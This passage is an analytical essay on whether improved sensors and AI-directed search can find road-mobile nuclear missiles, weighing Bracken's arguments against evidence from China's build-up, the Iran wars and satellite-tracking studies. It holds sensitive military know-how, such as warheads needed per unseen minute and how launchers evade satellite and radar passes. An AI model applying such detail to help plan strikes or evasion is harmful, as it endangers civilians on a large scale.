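Between the second and third steps, a government can keep warheads a set distance from the missiles, perhaps half a kilometre or five kilometres, and shorten that distance as war gets closer. Bracken says there is reason to believe that many newer nuclear states have such rules, but he doesn't give a source. Under "negative control", which goes beyond the last step, crews fire unless they receive a signal to hold at set intervals, say every two hours.

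Delegating launch authority is a particularly hard choice. If crews cannot launch without an order, an enemy might destroy headquarters and hope that the order never reaches them. Long and Green note that even countries under heavy threat have been reluctant to delegate, and they found no evidence that Pakistan had done so.

According to Bracken, a hunter with the right sensors and enough practice could detect every step, though the order of the steps may vary between countries. He expects crews to join warhead and missile in the field, but one study cited by Kristensen and colleagues suggests that China's mobile brigades do this at the level of the regional missile base, so the warheads may go on before the launchers scatter.

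The ladder assumes that missiles and warheads start out apart. Bracken writes that "no country in the 21st century" puts warheads on its mobile missiles in peacetime, though earlier he says "nearly all countries" keep them separate. The weaker claim is right. Kristensen and colleagues think China stores nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers, whereas the United States and Russia keep warheads on operational missiles. Their comparison isn't specific to mobile missiles, but road launchers make up a large part of Russia's operational land-based force, so the stronger claim is almost certainly wrong for Russia. A Russian dispersal would skip the second and third steps, leaving an enemy fewer warning signs and less time.

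### Dispersal as a signal

A leader may also disperse missiles so that they will be seen. Bracken expects this to be more common than strikes, because it lets a weak state frighten an enemy or pull a powerful friend into a crisis. The United States used bomber alerts this way in 1962 and during the 1973 Middle East war. By Bracken's account, South Africa's strategy in the 1980s was to move its six atomic bombs where American satellites would detect them. A government could send out only a few launchers, or launchers without warheads, and could choose a route it knows satellites are watching.

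The first stage of a bluff looks much like the first stage of an attack. Better sensors could reveal whether the warheads have left storage, which might reassure a nervous enemy. But they would also pick up small movements that nobody meant as a message, and Bracken doubts that a president's staff could sort this out for the first time in the middle of a crisis. He also worries that one country's dispersal could set off alerts in others. And a country that displays its force to send a signal also shows the enemy how that force moves.

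### More missiles

Bracken thought the most likely long-term response to better search was to build more nuclear missiles and to use decoys and other deception. In May 2019 the head of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency forecast that China's arsenal would double within a decade. Bracken suggested that this growth might reflect Beijing's understanding of how effective AI-directed search was becoming.

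China's arsenal has grown faster than that forecast. The Pentagon put the stockpile in the "low-200s" in 2020, and Kristensen and colleagues put it at about 620 in July 2026. By those figures it has roughly tripled in six years, although the researchers describe a doubling over the past five. They say they can match the Pentagon's recent figure of more than 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new silos. Tables from SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, summarise the same team's work, so they are not an independent check.

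The buildup may have slowed, since the Pentagon reported that China's stockpile stayed in the low 600s through 2024. The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, as saying in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate". That can only be true of recent estimates, because in 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994.

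Bracken was therefore right about the direction of change, but not necessarily about its cause. China's biggest change is about 350 new silos, which are easy to find. Work on the three main fields began in March 2020, six months before his report came out, and outside researchers described them publicly in 2021. Max-min theory suggests that a planner who feared better search for mobile missiles might well go back to silos. But China has also built several new bases for road-mobile launchers. Bracken could explain either choice as a response to better search, so neither is strong evidence for his view.

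China may have had other reasons to build the silos. The fields lie beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, and attacking them would use up many warheads. The Pentagon believes China has loaded more than 100 of the 320 silos, but Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in commercial satellite images. An attacker who could not tell which silos were full would have to target all 320, using 640 warheads at two per silo to destroy perhaps 100 missiles. Hiding which silos are full is a kind of deception that needs no AI, and the United States considered a similar shell game in Utah in the late Cold War.

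China may also want to launch before incoming warheads arrive. The Pentagon infers this from China's new early-warning satellites and from the silos, whose solid-fuel missiles can be fired quickly. In a 2021 exercise, a Chinese missile battalion was told that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes. The standard procedure was to evacuate, but the commander ordered an immediate launch. It is unclear from the Chinese account whether the unit was nuclear, and Kristensen and colleagues caution that such drills do not prove a change of policy. If China is moving toward earlier launch, that would fit the "loosening of the nuclear trigger" that Bracken feared, though accurate missiles alone could have caused it. Some American officials think Beijing simply wants to match the United States.

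Of these explanations, China's general fear of losing its nuclear weapons to a first strike seems the most likely, and fear that the weapons could be found is probably part of it. China is working on early warning and on ways to hide its nuclear forces from enemy sensors. But there is no direct evidence that AI-directed search drove the build-up.

North Korea is a weaker test. Outside estimates of its arsenal rose from 30 to 40 warheads in early 2020 to about 50 in early 2025, but these estimates are much less certain than those for China. Bracken wrote in 2020 that North Korea had been slow to recognize the threat from improved tracking. If so, its arsenal had grown up to then for other reasons, such as the wish to be able to hit the United States.

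## The case that hiding still works, and the evidence since 2020

Other scholars had argued before Bracken that nuclear forces were becoming easier to find. The best-known version is "The New Era of Counterforce", a 2017 article by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 Belfer Center policy brief on the article, they estimate that a submarine-launched warhead's chance of destroying a hardened silo rose from about 9 percent in 1985 to about 90 percent in 2017. Finding mobile missiles "remains a major challenge", they write, but they argue that better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors are making the missiles harder to hide, and that weaker states with small arsenals will struggle to keep their forces safe.

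Their test case was North Korea, and they calculated how much of its road network sensors could cover. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, accepts the trend they describe but points to a footnote where they admit that the results do not carry over directly to much bigger countries such as Russia and China.

The opposing camp holds that defenders can use new technology too, so even a small arsenal can survive with sensible spending. The Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program*, a research proposal on tracking mobile missiles, puts Glaser and Fetter (2016) in this camp. The proposal leans the same way but argues that neither side has worked out what it takes to track a whole force. Some launchers will probably be out of sight when an attacker decides to strike, so the attacker would have to follow them for days or weeks beforehand, including at night and in bad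 weather.

### Gaps in coverage

A launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of 314 square kilometres after 15 minutes out of sight, and in about 5,000 after an hour. The attacker only has to cover the roads, though. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, took China's average at the time, 0.17 kilometres of standard road per square kilometre, and assumed that a 100-kiloton warhead would destroy any launcher within about 2.9 kilometres. His method gives these figures for a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour:

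| Time unseen | Area it could be in | Roads in that area | Warheads needed to cover the roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 35 sq km | 6 km | 1 |
| 15 minutes | 314 sq km | 53 km | 9 |
| 1 hour | 5,000 sq km | 850 km | 150 |

Li's own example allows 14 minutes, the flight time of a missile from a submarine 4,000 kilometres away. Destroying each launcher then takes eight warheads, or 16 where the roads are very dense. Li assumed that China would have 20 such mobile missiles. The United States had more than 1,600 submarine warheads of this kind, enough to destroy all 20 if it knew where they were when it fired. Driving around therefore does little to protect a small force that the enemy can see, so the launchers have to hide.

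Because satellite orbits are predictable, a crew can stay under cover while a satellite is overhead and drive once it has gone. According to the Stanton Foundation proposal, a gap of tens of minutes is enough to move tens of kilometres, and if the crew hides again before the next pass, the attacker loses track of the launcher for as long as it stays hidden. Li suggested that China occasionally move a few missiles in peacetime, under cloud cover and without their warheads, which would also be less alarming than dispersing them in a crisis.

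Radar satellites work at night and through cloud. They detect moving vehicles by the slight change in frequency of echoes from objects moving towards or away from them, so they can't distinguish a launcher from the background if it stops or drives across the beam. Obstacles beside the road also block the radar's view. Li calculated that a radar satellite passing over would have less than a one-in-four chance of seeing a launcher on a road with a row of three-storey buildings beside it, and almost no chance if there were trees on both sides.

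In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, MacDonald simulated constellations of these satellites. He found that tracking launchers would take at least 50 satellites, costing a few hundred billion dollars in total, and that defenders already had, or could cheaply get, ways to defeat them.

The United States has started building such a system anyway. *Space Force preps infrastructure, operators for target-tracking mission* (Albon, 2025) reported that in August 2025 the Space Force planned to launch its first satellites for tracking moving ground targets within a year. In July 2026, the nominee to lead the service named moving-target tracking as a top priority, along with the ability to disrupt Chinese military space systems, according to *Space Force Chief Nominee Schiess Counts Moving Target Indication Among Top Priorities* (Wolfe, 2026). By September 2026 the service had its first operational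 unit for the mission, though Aviation Week's *USSF Preps First Space Surveillance Squadron Before New MTI Launches* indicates that new satellites were still to come. Aviation Week's *Space Force Expects Demonstrable AMTI Capability In Two Years* includes a forecast of a full constellation by 2028, but that forecast appears to be for tracking aircraft, not trucks.

US Army and Marine Corps missile launchers also have to avoid being found by Chinese surveillance, and *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling, 2026) treats their survival as an open question.

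Drones can stay over one area, unlike satellites in low orbit, and two wars with Iran have shown how much difference that makes. Israel fought Iran for twelve days in June 2025, and Israel and the United States attacked it again from 28 February to 8 April 2026. Both campaigns targeted the mobile launchers of Iran's conventionally armed missiles. Fabian Hoffmann, a missile researcher writing for the think tank CEPA, calls the 2025 campaign arguably the first to destroy launchers from the air on a large scale. He presumes that in 2026 many drones circled over Iran almost unopposed, waiting for launchers to come out, and he gives much of the credit to pre-war intelligence on storage bases and dispersal routes. A launcher that could not evade the drones was hit within minutes, according to The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026). During the Scud hunt of 1991, hitting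 a launcher after it was spotted could take 50 minutes or more.

This depended on control of the air. Ynetnews reported during the 2025 war that the hunt was far less effective in central and eastern Iran, where Israeli jets had only limited air superiority and had to refuel on the way. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, acknowledges that the United States could not count on controlling the air at all in a war with China.

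Launchers have lasted longer where the hunter could not fly freely overhead. Ukraine received its first American HIMARS rocket launchers in June 2022. Russian aircraft rarely flew over Ukrainian-held territory, and Russia's first visually confirmed kill of a HIMARS came only in March 2024. In Yemen, the United States bombed the Houthi movement from mid-March to early May 2025. The Houthis shot down several American surveillance drones during the campaign, and two days before the truce one of their missiles landed beside Israel's main airport. But HIMARS is much smaller than the launcher of a long-range nuclear missile, and neither Russia nor the United States had spent years preparing, as Israel had.

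### Decoys, tunnels and silence

Radar is the only sensor that can watch wide areas at night and through cloud, so a defender who defeats it reopens that gap in coverage. The Stanton Foundation proposal suggests using jammers and simple decoys, and contrasts them with the remedies for noisy Soviet submarines, which existed but were hard to put into service. This difference weakens Bracken's submarine precedent. He would probably answer that a decoy seldom fools several kinds of sensor at once, but those sensors have to be working in the right place, and somebody has to combine their reports. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist quoted in Inside Science, asks whether anyone can do this reliably and fast enough to act on the results. AI can also help the hider. Edward Geist of RAND argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that it may thicken the fog of war because it is useful for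 deception too.

Iran relied mainly on tunnels, keeping missiles and launchers in large underground bases. In 2025 Israeli aircraft hit the launchers as they drove out, then struck the entrances to trap the rest inside. FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025), from the institute that published Bracken's report, attributes this to Iran's weak air defences. Hoffmann thinks the big bunkers helped the attackers in 2026. An enemy that knows where a tunnel is can watch a few exits instead of a whole road network.

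The tunnels did protect what stayed inside. After the 2026 ceasefire, US intelligence concluded that Iran had regained access to about 90 percent of its underground missile sites, according to The New Arab's *Despite Trump's claims, US intelligence says Iran retains 70% of missile arsenal*. Some 100 launchers had been trapped but were potentially recoverable, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. officials say Iran retains significant military capability despite heavy losses*. Blocking tunnel entrances helps when the aim is to reduce the next day's salvo, but against a nuclear force it only delays retaliation unless the attacker can keep the entrances blocked.

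Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, suggests in the Financial Times' *Military briefing* (2026) that Iranian crews were using field telephones or messengers, because the enemy would intercept radios and mobile phones. He adds that local commanders had a good sense of what to do without orders. Hoffmann likewise presumes that small units were firing on authority given in advance, and observes that Iran's launches became smaller and less coordinated. Bracken feared that a hunted nuclear force would delegate launch authority in much the same way.

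The Iranian campaigns provide less evidence about AI. Hoffmann and CSIS attribute the results to drones, infiltration, precision weapons and years of intelligence work, and neither gives AI a role. AI may well have sorted the drone footage, but the public evidence supports Bracken's general point about search more clearly than his claim that AI integrates the search effort.

### Finding nearly all of them

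An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power has to find almost every launcher at about the same time. Iran's losses fall well short of that on every estimate. CSIS reports an Israeli claim to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of the force, in the 2025 war. Analysts Nicole Grajewski and Ankit Panda put the loss at about half of an estimated 400 launchers, according to Hvylya's *Foreign Affairs details how Iran's missile launches handed Israel a strategic advantage*.

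The figures for 2026 vary even more. The table combines reports from The Algemeiner's *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses* (2026), The Soufan Center (2026) and The New Arab's *Battered but not broken* (2026) with the later intelligence estimate.

| Date in 2026 | Who made the estimate | Launchers still usable | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Israeli military | About 160 of 500 | The Algemeiner |
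| Early April | Israeli military | 20 to 25% | The Soufan Center |
| Early April | US intelligence | About half | The Soufan Center |
| Late April | US officials | Possibly 60% | The New Arab |
| May | US intelligence | About 70% of mobile launchers | The New Arab |

The two governments apparently used different criteria. The American figures probably rose after the ceasefire because Iran was digging out launchers that the bombing had trapped. The 70 percent figure is disputed. *Evaluating the Damage to Iran’s Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026), from FDD, a Washington institute that sees a strong argument for further strikes, estimates that Iran lost about half its launchers. The American commander in the region called press reports that Iran had kept 70 percent of its missiles "not accurate", but he gave no number.

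Progress also slowed after the first successes. By mid-March, another week of heavy bombing had left Iran's launcher count largely unchanged, according to Bloomberg reporting in The Express Tribune's *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026). Launches did fall by more than 90 percent in two weeks, according to an analyst quoted by DW, although a growing share of the missiles fired got through. In November 2026, US intelligence still estimated that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 ballistic missiles. Officials had little confidence in the estimate because the weapons were hard to track, according to Stephen N R in *Has Iran’s surviving missile arsenal changed Trump’s war calculations?*.

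Even by the lowest Israeli estimate, Iran still had 20 percent of its 500 launchers, or 100, after five weeks of attack. Hoffmann counts some 600 to 700 ballistic missiles that Iran fired in the first six days. A nuclear attacker would have hours at most before the other side could retaliate, and could not improve its search by watching where missiles were launched. But it would not need to be as precise as Israel, since on Li's figures a handful of warheads can make up for several minutes of uncertainty about a launcher's location. It might also catch most of the launchers in their garrisons.

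That last possibility matters a great deal for China. *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) modelled Chinese retaliation against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found that retaliation "has been and remains far from assured". Wu concludes that China needs very little to feel that it can deter an attack. In his account, China can live with doubt about whether its missiles would survive because the enemy has to live with the same doubt. He therefore belongs only loosely with those who think hiding works.

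CSIS reran Wu's model for China's forces in 2025 and 2035. In the model, few mobile missiles survive a surprise attack in peacetime. If the force is on high alert and American surveillance keeps improving, at most 22 launchers survive in the 2030s, with fewer than 30 working warheads of 425 kilotons each. CSIS considers 30 a small number for an arsenal of that size and thinks future missile defences might have some chance of intercepting them, but accepts that they would devastate American cities. The two camps disagree partly about sensors and partly about how many surviving warheads it takes to deter a president, and I don't expect better satellites to settle the second question.

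Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers on 1 June 2025 came closer to a surprise first strike. Ukraine's security service hid small drones in cargo trucks, parked them near five airbases inside Russia and launched the drones at the aircraft. Bracken had described hiding drones inside the target country. CSIS counts 40 aircraft "successfully targeted", though not necessarily destroyed. It cites experts who think the attack may have damaged or destroyed up to 70 percent of Russia's operational strategic bombers.

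But the bombers were parked at known bases, so Ukraine did not have to search for them. The hard part was getting weapons close to them, which took 18 months of planning. The attack is therefore more a warning about launchers in garrison than about launchers on the road. Russia also kept its nuclear missiles and submarines, so Ukraine was never trying to prevent retaliation.

### If AI becomes much stronger

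Some recent writers expect AI to expose the people who run nuclear forces. In *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 specialists for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit. They report no consensus, but conclude that secrecy no longer protects nuclear forces as well as it did. AI can search data from phones, apps and data brokers for daily routines and departures from them. One of their examples is a Ukrainian missile strike on New Year's Day 2023 that killed 89 Russian soldiers, whose phones, according to Moscow, had revealed their position. This supports Bracken's idea of phones as touchpoints, though soldiers gathered in one place are an easier target than a crew on the move.

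*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the more radical forecast that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build. A country with a lead in AI might then be able to disarm a rival before the rival could respond. The essayist pimpale works through such a scenario in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* and estimates that it would take two to five years once one country had a large enough lead.

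That scenario depends less on finding trucks than one might expect, because the attacker strikes without warning while the launchers are in garrison. Tracking becomes critical only if the defender has already dispersed them. The attacker relies on missile defence to stop whatever survives, which would take thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space. The United States currently has 44 ground-based interceptors, and pimpale gives each a 55 percent chance of success.

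The forecast assumes that AI will be able to do most computer programming by the mid-2030s. This now looks too cautious, since AI already writes much of the code at the leading laboratories. But rapid progress in programming does not mean that satellites and interceptors can be built and tested as quickly. The essay accepts that physical experiments would eventually limit the pace, however capable the AI became.

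Cheaper hardware would address MacDonald's objection to the cost of space radar, but not his objection that jammers and decoys work against it. A tenfold saving would cut the cost from a few hundred billion dollars to a few tens of billions, which the United States or China could afford, but the defender might also be able to build jammers and decoys more cheaply. Pimpale agrees that defenders could add tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, but expects the country with better AI to find answers faster than they can adapt. The forecast depends heavily on that assumption. A defender that shared this expectation could also keep more of its launchers out of their garrisons at all times, with the risks of accident and lost control that Bracken described.
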